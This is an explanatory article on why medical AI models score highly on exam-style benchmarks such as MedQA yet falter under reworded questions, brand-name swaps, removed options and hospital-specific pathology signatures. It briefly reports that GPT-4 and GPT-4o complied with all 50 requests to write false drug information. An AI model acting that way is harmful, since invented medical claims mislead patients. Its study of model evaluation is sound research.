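# Medical AI models that score well on benchmarks but fail deeper tests of knowledge

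## Medical foundation models, their benchmarks and how a high score can mislead

A medical foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many medical tasks. Some developers build these models specifically for medicine, but the term also covers general-purpose models when people use them to answer medical questions. Between 2022 and 2024, the best models went from failing US medical licensing questions to answering about 96% of them correctly. Researchers have since found that models perform worse when a question is reworded or missing information, or when the task is closer to real care. This matters because most claims about what a model can do in medicine are based on exam-style scores.

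The models come in several kinds. Language models take in text and produce text. General-purpose ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, can answer medical questions, and the most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models. Medically tuned models, such as Google's Med-PaLM 2 and MedGemma, are general models with further training on medical material. Vision-language models also accept images, so a user can submit an X-ray and ask about it. Pathology encoders output numbers instead of text. They turn a small square of a microscope slide into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers then train a simple classifier on those numbers to recognise, say, a tumour.

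### The main benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed answers that researchers use to score and compare models. The most widely used benchmark in medicine is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected from professional medical board exams in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* Its English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, including 1,273 in the test set. A typical question opens with a vignette, a short written description of a patient, and ends with four or five answer options.

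*MedQA* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, includes a sample question about a 27-year-old woman with a mutation in a chloride transporter, a history of chronic bronchitis and an infertile brother. The model must pick the vitamin-deficiency complication that her illness might cause. A doctor would recognise cystic fibrosis, recall that it hampers the absorption of fat and therefore of vitamins A, D, E and K, and choose slow blood clotting, which results from a lack of vitamin K. The wrong options, or distractors, all describe features of B-vitamin deficiencies.

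*MedMCQA* (2022) introduced a much larger set of the same name, with about 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams in 21 subjects. These questions are shorter, and most test a single fact. VQA-RAD pairs radiology images with questions about them. Other questions come from two medical journals. The Image Challenge in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) shows a clinical picture with a line or two of history and five possible answers. The Clinical Challenge in *JAMA* gives a fuller case, usually with an image, and four possible answers.

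### The rise of MedQA scores

The best method that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gives 60% as the human passing mark and 87% as the score of human experts. By 2022 the record was about 50%. In December 2022, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues) reported 67.6% for Google's Flan-PaLM, though doctors who read the model's longer answers still found important gaps. Five months later Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5%, according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023).

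Some of the next gains came from better prompting. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) lists 78.9% for GPT-4 given only the question and 90.2% for a GPT-4 model with Medprompt. Medprompt shows the model similar solved questions, has it write out its reasoning step by step (a chain of thought) and takes a vote over several runs with the options shuffled. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason before answering, and it scored 96.0% without Medprompt.

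MedQA scores have risen little since. GPT-5 scored 95.6% in *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025). By April 2026, Vals AI had stopped running MedQA on new models because almost all of them scored above 95%; o1 still led with 96.52%. In October 2026, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues) tested 15 set-ups of text-generating models, including GPT-6 Luna. The best reached 96.86%, less than one point above o1-preview's score two years earlier. Scores on other benchmarks have more room to rise. In the same 2025 evaluation, GPT-5 scored 90.0% on MedMCQA and only 74.2% on VQA-RAD.

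Small differences between top scores mean little, and sometimes large ones do too. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3% in Vals AI's test and 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's. The two tests used different selections of MedQA questions, but the gap probably has more to do with the prompts and how the scoring software read the model's answers than with medical knowledge. Some answer keys are also doubtful. Twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study all missed 107 of its 3,076 questions, which came from four benchmarks, and on 94 of the 107, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107.

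### Scoring well without the knowledge

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. MedQA has been public since 2020, so for most large models nobody outside the developer can rule it out. Medical question sets also overlap with one another. *MedPsy* (2026) found MedQA training questions in the test set of MedXpertQA, a separate benchmark, and excluded the overlapping items from its final scores. Models do retain such material. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) trained models on medical question sets and then removed answer options, and the models regenerated 14% to 21% of the removed options.

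Contamination is hard to detect without access to a model's training data. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) tests four detectors on open models. One compares different orderings of a dataset's examples. A model that was not trained on the dataset should assign about the same probability to the examples in any order, so if the published order is more probable than nearly all of 10,000 random shuffles, the model was probably trained on the file. This test indicated that all five medical and general models had been trained on the public copy of OmniMedVQA, a set of medical image questions, but found no such sign for VQA-RAD. Two other detectors look for questions that are unusually easy for a model. They also flagged BLIP-2, an older non-medical model that is very unlikely to have been trained on the questions, and the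 paper concludes that neither detector is reliable on its own.

The evidence suggests that contamination raises scores modestly. Nori and colleagues gave o1-preview 275 text-only questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, which took place after the model's knowledge cutoff. It answered 98.2% correctly, while human candidates need about 80% to pass. Memorizing those questions cannot explain the score, but the exam was multiple choice, so the format may still have helped the model.

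In November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only a question's answer options and asked it to write the question. The strongest models managed this for about a quarter of the questions. Their success may not reflect memorization, because a doctor who saw the four options of the cystic fibrosis question could guess that it concerned vitamin deficiency without having read it. The reconstructions that passed as matches recovered, on average, only 18.5% of the original question's words. A failed reconstruction also doesn't prove that a question is new to a model.

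Models scored 88.4% on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on those they could not. Familiarity may account for the gap, or the reconstructable questions may be easier. Either way, the models kept most of their accuracy on questions they could not reconstruct.

The multiple-choice format makes a much bigger difference. When the same study withheld the options and had another model grade the free-text answers, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. All twelve models lost at least about 24 points, and the two medically tuned models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most (40.0 and 37.6 points). Given the options, a model can rule out implausible ones or identify a correct answer that it would not have produced unaided.

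Part of this fall probably comes from sound answers being marked wrong. Without the options, a model could answer the cystic fibrosis question with "night blindness, from a lack of vitamin A", which is medically sound but does not match the key. The grader was reliable (an outside expert, a veterinarian, agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts), but that does not help when the key leaves out correct answers. It is unclear how many of the 31 lost points come from questions like this.

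Multiple-choice options also make the differences between models look smaller. Over all four benchmarks, the larger of two models from the same provider led the smaller by 8.7 points on average. On the three benchmarks where the options could be withheld, the lead was 10.1 points with them and 13.4 without. This matters to hospitals that cannot send patient data outside and so need a model small enough to run themselves. Their choice among small models also makes a large difference, because the six smaller models scored between 67.5% and 94.0% on MedQA.

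A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without the medical knowledge the question is meant to test. In text, the cue may be in the phrasing of the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier work in which models often beat a simple baseline when shown only the options. The vignette can also contain cues. *Counting Clues* (2025) found that, on 719 MedQA questions asking for the most likely diagnosis, a lightweight statistical method that tallies clues in the text could match a language model. It is debatable whether this counts as a shortcut, since knowing which findings go with which disease is medical knowledge. But the result suggests that many diagnosis questions require less reasoning than a high score seems to imply.

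Even without contamination or shortcuts, a model's score can mislead if the exam measures the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models evaluated their models on public benchmarks built from exams. Licensing exams have some credibility as tests of people because examiners have refined them over decades and researchers have checked the scores against doctors' later careers.

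None of that evidence carries over to a language model. A student who can recall the treatment of a rare disease has usually also learned to take a history and notice when information is missing, but a model may recall the treatment without having those other skills. Alaa and colleagues propose testing the link by matching exam vignettes to similar patients in hospital records and checking whether a model's accuracy on the vignettes predicts its accuracy on the patients. Their first experiments with clinical data found significant gaps.

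### A shortcut in images: the hospital's signature

Pathology has the clearest example of a shortcut, because researchers can measure it inside the model. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. These differences have no medical meaning, but they leave a visible pattern on every slide from a given hospital.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, asked how strongly ten pathology encoders register it. They took 2,000 image patches, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and computed each patch's embedding. For every patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. They then counted how many of these neighbours shared its cancer type and how many came from the same centre. The first total divided by the second, over all patches, is the robustness index.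 Above 1, biology shapes the embeddings more than the hospital does; below 1, the hospital wins.

Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1 (1.2). Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings predicted the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

The hospital signature also contributed to errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier assigned a patch to the wrong cancer type, the researchers checked which hospitals the neighbours behind the mistake came from. If the hospital had no influence, a fifth of those neighbours would come from the same hospital as the patch. Among the closest neighbours in Phikon-v2, over 95% did.

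A classifier can in principle ignore what an encoder captures about the hospital a slide came from. But if hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, for instance because one centre contributed mostly healthy tissue, the classifier may learn to use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a larger scale, with 20 encoders, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and found robustness deficits in all 20 encoders. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, one classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. If a conventional benchmark's test slides came from the same hospitals in the same proportions, it would miss this fault,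 and the shortcut would even raise the score.

The problem is at least partly fixable. Kömen and colleagues reduced the risk of such errors with corrections applied after training, though they could not eliminate it. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reported that further training raised the robustness of every encoder it covered. Scores rose towards about 0.9 out of 1 on a later version of the index, and the encoders lost little of their ability to separate biological classes.

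### Brittleness in two directions

Few language models let researchers examine their internals this way, so most researchers change the question and observe how the answers change. A deliberate, controlled change of this kind is called a perturbation. A model is brittle if its answers change greatly after a perturbation that should not matter, or stay the same after one that should.

Shuffling the answer options or adding a remark about the weather to a vignette should not change a model's answer. If the model switches from the right diagnosis to a wrong one, it was relying on something other than the clinical facts. A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the relevant facts change, which is easier to overlook because the answer may still look sensible. For example, a researcher might edit the vignette so that the patient is pregnant and the standard drug is dangerous. A model that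 still recommends the drug has probably matched the case to a familiar pattern and missed the detail. Other edits replace the correct option with "none of the other answers" or remove necessary evidence, such as the X-ray a question asks about. The right response may then be to abstain, either by declining to choose or by saying that none of the offered answers is right.

Neither failure is enough to show that a model "does not understand" medicine, partly because answers vary even when the questions stay the same. Freyer and colleagues ran the MedQA test three times on each of 13 "decision models", which return an option and a set of probabilities instead of text. All three runs agreed on 92.3% to 100% of questions, depending on the model, so the least consistent model gave different answers to nearly 8% of questions without any perturbation. A study that reports a few per cent of changed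 answers has to show that they exceed this background variation.

Editing a question may also change more than its designer intended. Removing options makes the question harder for everyone, and rewording a vignette can make it ambiguous. A model may also be right to give the same answer after an edit. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 of the 1,273 MedQA questions because they seemed to refer to pictures or other visual material missing from the text version, but did not check whether the image was needed. If the written history is enough to make the diagnosis, a correct answer without the picture is not evidence of a flaw in the model.

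Nori and colleagues note that human test-takers, like models, show slight biases from the order of the options. This doesn't mean that doctors lack medical knowledge. A model can also have knowledge and use shortcuts, and which of them determines its answer may vary from question to question. A perturbation test can measure how much the score on the original questions overstates the model's performance on altered ones, but it can't by itself show that the model lacks medical knowledge.

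### How often developers test for robustness

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, a 2025 comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, Xian, Baker and colleagues examined just over 50 biomedical foundation models, including language and vision-language models. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them, or about 16 models.

The most common evidence, reported for 33.3% of the models, was consistent performance across several datasets. Xian and colleagues consider this weak because the relations between the datasets are generally unknown. MedQA and MedXpertQA, for example, overlap. A model trained on MedQA's training questions has already been trained on some of the MedXpertQA test, so a good score there is weaker evidence that its ability carries over to new material. More demanding checks were rare. Developers used data from outside hospitals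 or other external sites for 9.8% of the models, deliberately shifted data for 5.9% and synthetic data for 3.9%. These figures cover only published tests, and some developers may have run others.

Xian and colleagues suggest that developers list the disturbances a model is likely to face in each intended use, and test it against those rather than run every possible test. For a chatbot that advises on over-the-counter medicines, their list includes typing errors, missing patient information, drug interactions and questions about drugs that do not exist.

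## One medical fact asked in several forms

A licensing exam usually tests a fact once, in one form. A question might describe a man with high blood pressure and list lisinopril among the options, and a model that picks it gets the mark. Someone who knows what lisinopril is for should also recognise the fact when a question starts from the drug instead of the disease, contains a "not" or uses a brand name. Several research groups have tested whether language models can do this. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Repeating the tests on newer models will raise the same problems of interpretation.

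### How a knowledge base stores a fact

Medical knowledge bases store facts as triples. A triple has a head, a relation and a tail, as in (lisinopril, may treat, high blood pressure). Many triples together form a knowledge graph, which Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *GraphMERT*, describe as a network of entities joined by arrows that stand for relations. One of the largest sources is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US collection of medical vocabularies. It contains over 3.8 million concepts and 78 million relations, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*

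Triples are useful for testing because a program can turn them into thousands of new questions. A model is unlikely to have memorised the exact wording of these questions, and a researcher can change a question's form without changing the fact it tests.

### Eight versions of one statement

PretexEval, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Reliable and Diverse Evaluation of LLM Medical Knowledge Mastery*, turns each triple into eight statements. It uses three transformations. Inversion reverses the relation, so that the sentence starts from the disease instead of the drug. Instantiation applies the general fact to a patient. Double negation uses the rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false: the program adds a "not" and changes the expected answer to "false". Each transformation can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 forms. For "may treat", the templates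 produce roughly these statements:

| Form | Statement | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Lisinopril might treat high blood pressure. | True |
| Inverted | High blood pressure may be treated by lisinopril. | True |
| Applied to a patient | A patient who takes lisinopril can treat high blood pressure. | True |
| Inverted, applied | A patient with high blood pressure should take lisinopril. | True |
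| Negated | Lisinopril is not able to treat high blood pressure. | False |
| Inverted, negated | High blood pressure cannot be treated by lisinopril. | False |
| Applied, negated | Taking lisinopril has no effect on high blood pressure. | False |
| Inverted, applied, negated | A patient with high blood pressure has no need to take lisinopril. | False |

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, then rephrases each sentence without changing its structure. The researchers also make a false version of each triple by replacing its tail with a random wrong one, as in (lisinopril, may treat, asthma). This reverses all eight expected answers. The tested model gets five solved examples and answers "true" or "false", so guessing scores 50%.

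Zhou and colleagues tested 12 models on samples from two knowledge bases. MedLAMA draws on the UMLS and covers genes, cells, diseases and drugs. DiseK covers the symptoms, affected body sites, drugs and operations for 1,000 common diseases. The table compares accuracy on one plain template sentence per fact with average accuracy over all eight forms.

| Model | MedLAMA, one form | MedLAMA, eight forms | DiseK, one form | DiseK, eight forms |
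|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.6% | 76.9% | 79.7% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.1% | 66.2% | 73.5% | 60.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 76.4% | 57.5% | 59.9% | 53.9% |

GPT-4o, the newest of the 12 models, lost only four or five points, although the researchers tested it on 200 triples per knowledge base to save money. GPT-3.5-turbo was less than four points behind GPT-4o on the plain MedLAMA sentences but more than 15 behind across eight forms, so testing with a single form missed most of the difference between them.

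Negation caused most of the older models' losses. When the researchers added the transformations one at a time on MedLAMA, inversion lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's average only from 79.4% to 77.6%. Adding the negated forms lowered it to 68.2%, which implies that the model got only about 59% of the negated statements right. The same calculation gives about 45% for Vicuna 7B, worse than guessing, as if the model often ignored the "not". For GPT-4o it gives about 83%, close to its score on the affirmative forms. Trouble with negation is a real fault in a medical tool, but it is a general weakness in language processing and is weak evidence of how well a model knows drugs.

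The wording of some forms is a more serious problem. "May treat" does not imply "should take". Lisinopril may treat high blood pressure, but a pregnant patient with high blood pressure should not take it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they also use "equivalent" for one-way implications. One of the DiseK templates produces a statement that isn't implied even one way. It turns the fact that cough is a symptom of lung cancer into the statement that a patient with a cough is very likely to have lung cancer. The expected answer is "true", so a doctor, who would say "false", would be marked wrong.

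Two doctors reviewed statements from 50 triples and rated them as highly reliable, but all 50 came from MedLAMA, so the review did not cover the cough template, which belongs to DiseK. The choice of rephrasing model seems to matter less, since scores hardly changed when the researchers replaced Llama 3 with Microsoft's Phi-3. *MediEval* (2025) avoids part of the problem by labelling each statement twice, once for whether it agrees with medical knowledge and once for whether the patient's record supports it.

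### What a joint score can show

PretexEval also has a stricter measure, joint accuracy, which counts a fact as mastered only if the model gets all eight forms right. Independent errors alone can make this score low. If a model answers each form correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all m forms right with probability p^m. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of eight forms would get all eight right 0.9^8, or 43%, of the time. At GPT-4o's MedLAMA average of 81.7%, the figure is 20%.

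Real errors are rarely independent. A model with an average of 90% could have a joint score as high as 90%, if it got every form wrong for a tenth of the facts and every form right for the rest, or as low as 20%, if no fact had more than one error. A joint score well above the 43% expected from independent errors therefore suggests that the model lacks certain facts and is consistent about the others. A score well below 43% suggests that it keeps failing on particular forms. In the extreme case, a model that always fails on one form and never on the other seven has an average of 87.5% and a joint score of zero.

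Joint scores are also very sensitive to bad wording. If one of a fact's eight statements is badly worded, a model with perfect knowledge loses an eighth of that fact in the average score but all of it in the joint score. A wrong triple spoils all eight forms at once, so it lowers both scores equally. If 2% of the statements in each form were faulty, and the faults fell on different facts at random, a model with perfect knowledge would have a joint score of only 85%.

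Zhou and colleagues found that joint accuracy fell as they added forms, and that it fell faster than when Llama 3 70B freely wrote eight statements for each fact. They took this as a sign of inconsistency, but some of the pattern follows from the averages alone. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 76.7% on Llama's freely written MedLAMA statements and 66.2% on PretexEval's. If errors were independent, those averages would give joint scores of 12% and 4% across eight statements. Joint accuracy can support a claim of shallow knowledge only where it falls below such a baseline. A comparison with doctors would also help, but Zhou and colleagues did not test any on the statements.

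### Four types of question

Three months earlier, in June 2024, the same group had varied the type of question instead of the sentence. *MultifacetEval* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents 800 MedQA questions in four forms. The first is the usual multiple-choice question. The second, a revision question, adds an answer ("Alice's answer: A") and asks the model to confirm or correct it. The third, a multiple-answer question, can have several right options, and the model must select all of them and no others. The fourth, a true-false question, turns one option into a statement and leaves out the rest.

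Guessing succeeds much more often on some of these types than on others, so the table gives the chance level next to the scores. Each model wrote out its reasoning and answered five times, and the majority answer counted as final.

| Question type | Chance | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 20.0% | 60.4% | 59.4% |
| Revision | 20.0% | 50.1% | 40.2% |
| Multiple-answer | 3.2% | 22.4% | 34.5% |
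| True-false | 50.0% | 62.2% | 64.2% |

GPT-3.5-turbo's highest raw score was on true-false questions, but it was only 12 points above guessing. The model covered 51% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on multiple-choice questions and 24% on true-false questions. Gemini-pro covered 49% and 28%. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo picked the right finding for a patient from a list, then judged a statement containing the same finding to be false.

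The researchers also counted how many facts each model got right in all four question types. For GPT-3.5-turbo, this share was around 50% lower than its multiple-choice result on the MedQA questions, and around 40% lower on a companion set built from DiseK. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, the share fell almost to zero once the count included three types. The product of GPT-3.5-turbo's four MedQA accuracies is about 4%, so errors that were independent across the types would also have caused a steep fall. This comparison is rough because the joint count excludes negated questions. The researchers left them out because the models could hardly ever answer both a question and its negation correctly.

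Part of the drop on the MedQA set may come from the conversion. Many exam questions ask for the best of five options, and a statement such as "A chest X-ray is the most appropriate next step" is hard for anyone to judge without seeing the alternatives. The conversion rules did not check for this. The DiseK questions avoid the problem because they ask about facts directly. Gemini-pro scored 81.7% on the multiple-choice DiseK questions and 77.0% on the true-false ones. The gap that remains after allowing for chance more likely reflects a difference between recognising a fact among options and judging it alone.

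Newer models seem more consistent on at least one related task. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested models such as GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on judging the risk of bias in medical studies, a procedure in which the answer to one question determines whether another applies. The most capable models hardly ever broke that basic rule. The task depends more on following a procedure than on recalling medical facts, so the result is only indirect evidence of how GPT 5.1 would do on PretexEval.

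### Single facts from the UMLS

MultifacetEval required models to understand a vignette as well as know a fact, whereas Li and colleagues tried to test knowledge of the fact alone. Their Medical Knowledge Judgment dataset, released in February 2025, has 3,000 true-or-false statements, each based on a single UMLS relation between two concepts. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract medical terms from existing questions, then looked up the relations linked to those terms. For every true statement, they made three false ones by replacing the second concept with another of the same type. GPT-4o-mini accepted one false statement that codeine is a contraindicated drug for deep vein thrombosis.

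OpenAI's three models averaged 83%, Anthropic's Claude 3 models 77% and Meta's small Llama 3 models 68%. However, three in four statements are false, so a program that always answered "false" would score 75% and beat Meta's models. Scores on true statements are more informative. GPT-4o scored about 85% overall, but rejected 92% of the false statements and accepted only 64% of the true ones. MeLlama 13B, a much smaller model with medical training, was among the models that did better on true statements, accepting 79% of them.

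Accuracy also varied by subject, averaging 95% across the models for proteins and 41% for signs and symptoms. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to rare concepts, and the weak categories tended to contain terms that appear less often in the medical literature. Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, since one of their examples of a rare term is asterixis, the flapping tremor of liver failure, which medical students learn to look for at the bedside.

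Errors in the answer key could explain some of the missed points. The researchers checked each false statement against the triples they had collected, and fewer than 1% matched a recorded fact, but this check cannot detect true relations that nobody had recorded. Experts built the UMLS, and 20 experts spent about three months annotating DiseK. The error rates of both should be much lower than those of automatically built graphs, which would lead a test to mark many correct answers wrong. In *MedKGent* (2025), two language models judged 85% and 88% of the triples extracted from medical abstracts to be valid. Belova and colleagues found that graphs built from diabetes papers were 40.2% factually accurate when a general language model did the extraction and 69.8% with their own method.

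Awkward wording is a less likely explanation here. When Li and colleagues added relevant entries from their own collection of facts to the prompt, GPT-4o accepted 99% of the true statements and its overall accuracy rose to 96.5%, so it could evidently understand the sentences. But the entries stated the facts in very similar words, and the model may have needed only to match sentences.

### Whether the models lack the facts

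*Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, June 2026) tested whether access to a medical knowledge graph raises a model's exam score, as it should if missing facts were the cause of wrong answers. The graph was PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases and symptoms. For each MedQA question, an AI agent queried the graph and passed the results to the answering model. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% without the graph and 92.0% with it. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 nano, went from 71.3% to 72.7%. A simpler way of retrieving triples did no better, and no score changed by more than 3.4 points.

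The same system worked very well on invented knowledge. The researchers built a graph of fictional drugs and diseases and asked four-option questions about it. All four models scored between 21% and 24% without the graph, close to chance, and between 98% and 100% with it. In a mixed test, the models answered questions on 24 textbook facts perfectly with or without the graph, which raised their scores only on the 80 invented facts.

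This is good evidence that a lack of textbook facts does not limit models' scores on MedQA. It does not conflict with PretexEval, because the study never reworded a fact. A model could reproduce every triple in PrimeKG and still fail on a negated version. The 24 textbook facts are weak evidence on their own, because the researchers chose facts that models reliably recall. Both researchers work for the company that makes the graph database in the study, but that interest is unlikely to explain their finding that the database did not help on MedQA.

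The word "only" in the title is too strong if "out-of-training" means "not public". UMLS facts are public, but looking them up still raised GPT-4o's score on Li and colleagues' test by almost 12 points. GPT-4o is older than GPT-5.2, and the UMLS contains many obscure relations that no licensing exam would cover. A model has probably learned most of the facts in an exam and fewer of those in a full medical vocabulary, even if its training data included both.

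Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also tested the models on 13 real drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models' training had ended. The models still matched about 84% of the conditions to the right drug, apparently because generic names contain clues, such as the ending "-penem" for a type of antibiotic. They almost always failed on pivekimab sunirine, which treats a rare blood cancer but has a name that gives no clue to its use.

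### Brand names and generic names

A brand name usually lacks the clues that a generic name gives about a drug's class. For example, "atorvastatin" is recognizable as a statin, but its brand name, "Lipitor", is not. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how models perform when exam questions switch between the two kinds of name. Its dataset, RABBITS, pairs 525 generic names with brand names. A program swapped the names in MedQA and MedMCQA, and two doctors removed questions in which the swap caused an error or ambiguity, such as a brand of skin cream replacing an intravenous drug. That left 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions.

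Accuracy fell by about four points on average. Llama 3 70B went from 76.6% to 69.7%, Claude 3 Opus from 86.1% to 81.6% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. GPT-4o's drop is a net loss of 21 questions out of 726, which could be partly noise. But 21 of the 23 models did worse with brand names, and chance would rarely produce such a one-sided result. The June 2024 version of the paper also contains some figures that are hard to believe. It lists GPT-3.5-turbo at 97.3% on the original questions, above GPT-4o, whereas MultifacetEval and earlier work put GPT-3.5-turbo at about 60% on MedQA.

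When Gallifant and colleagues asked models directly to match brand names with generic names in multiple-choice questions, the larger open and commercial models scored over 97%. They did not always apply this knowledge in longer questions, a pattern that PretexEval had suggested. In *When helpfulness backfires*, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also matched the names almost perfectly, yet complied with all 50 requests to write false information that relied on treating the two names as different drugs.

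Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the questions. They found eight-word sequences from 99% of MedQA test questions in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, but from only 34% of MedMCQA questions. This explanation does not fit the scores very well, because accuracy fell more on MedMCQA, the set with less overlap. Question length may matter more, because a MedQA vignette has many clues besides the drug name, while a one-line MedMCQA question may depend on the name alone. Brand names are also much rarer in training text; the median generic name appears about 137,000 times in Dolma and the median brand name about 700 times.

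Two versions of Llama 3 8B that other developers had tuned for medicine provide better evidence of overfitting. They scored 80% and 85% on the original questions, compared with 60% for the untuned model. With brand names they fell to 66% and 70%, losing about twice as many points as the untuned model. They still outscored it, so some of the benefit of the extra training carried over to the new names, though less than their original scores suggested.

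Patients often use brand names, and models use them more with patients than with clinicians. An exploratory count in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) covered responses that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline or its brand name, Zoloft. "Zoloft" appeared in 16.5% of those written for clinicians and 35.3% of those written for patients.

*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of drug-name endings by attaching real endings to invented stems to name non-existent drugs, such as "dimicillin". It asked ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, what each drug was, with "non-existent drug" as one of the options. The models were more likely to choose the matching drug class when the name had a real ending than when the whole word was invented, as with "dimiglimto". In this multiple-choice test, the effect was stronger in the larger models than in the small ones.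 Asking for step-by-step reasoning made models more cautious about invented drugs but slightly reduced their recognition of real ones.

To measure how much a model's apparent knowledge of real drugs depends on the endings of their names, the researchers compared the probability it gave to the correct definition under different names. For example, a model might give 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin, an invented name with the same ending, and 0.1 for dimiglimto, an invented name without it. Compared with dimiglimto, the real name adds 0.8 to the probability and the ending alone adds 0.6, so the ending accounts for 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the model's apparent knowledge. The published score averages this over ten invented variants of each name.

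Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, relied mainly on the name's ending for 12–18% of the 653 drugs, according to Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026). For another 51–59%, it showed little sign of any drug-specific knowledge. Reading the ending is a legitimate skill, and the World Health Organization standardises many endings so that people can do it. But drugs with the same ending can differ in important ways. Olmo described antazoline, an antihistamine, with the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant. The probability analysis covers only three open models of about 7 billion parameters, because it needs internal figures that many commercial developers don't release. As a result, nobody can apply it in the same way to most of the models that patients use.

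## Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers"

Replacing the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the other answers" is one way to measure how much a model depends on the correct answer being listed. The facts of the case stay the same, so a model that can identify the correct answer should detect that it is missing and choose the new option. Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed this swap in *None of the Others* as a general way to tell reasoning from memorisation. Within months, researchers at Stanford University had applied it to MedQA.

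### The swap in 68 exam questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer in each of 100 MedQA questions with "none of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the new versions and confirmed that this answer was correct in 68 of them. Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, describes one example, about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually corrects itself, so the original answer was "Reassurance". With that option gone, a model had to reject all the other original options to answer correctly.

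Six models answered the 68 questions in both forms, each writing out a chain of thought first.

| Model | Original questions | After the swap | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.65%) | 57 (83.82%) | 6 questions |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.59%) | 54 (79.41%) | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88.24%) | 42 (61.76%) | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (92.65%) | 40 (58.82%) | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85.29%) | 33 (48.53%) | 25 |
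| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (80.88%) | 29 (42.65%) | 26 |

All six did worse after the swap. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason before answering, lost the least.

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives different drops for three models: 23 questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 18 for GPT-4o. The drops in the table match the scores beside them, so the mistake is almost certainly in the text. Dolan's article for the news site PsyPost repeated the text's figures for Claude and GPT-4o.

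The confidence intervals also don't match the published scores. The researchers calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing 68 questions at random from the 68, with repeats allowed, working out the fall in accuracy, and doing this 1,000 times. Every fall calculated this way is a multiple of 1/68, but the published endpoints are all multiples of 1/74. DeepSeek-R1's interval, for example, runs from 2.70% to 18.92%, which is 2/74 to 14/74. Perhaps the researchers calculated the intervals on an earlier set of 74 questions and later dropped six. The intervals are probably still about the right width. The journal does not appear to have issued a correction.

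### Whether chance could explain the falls

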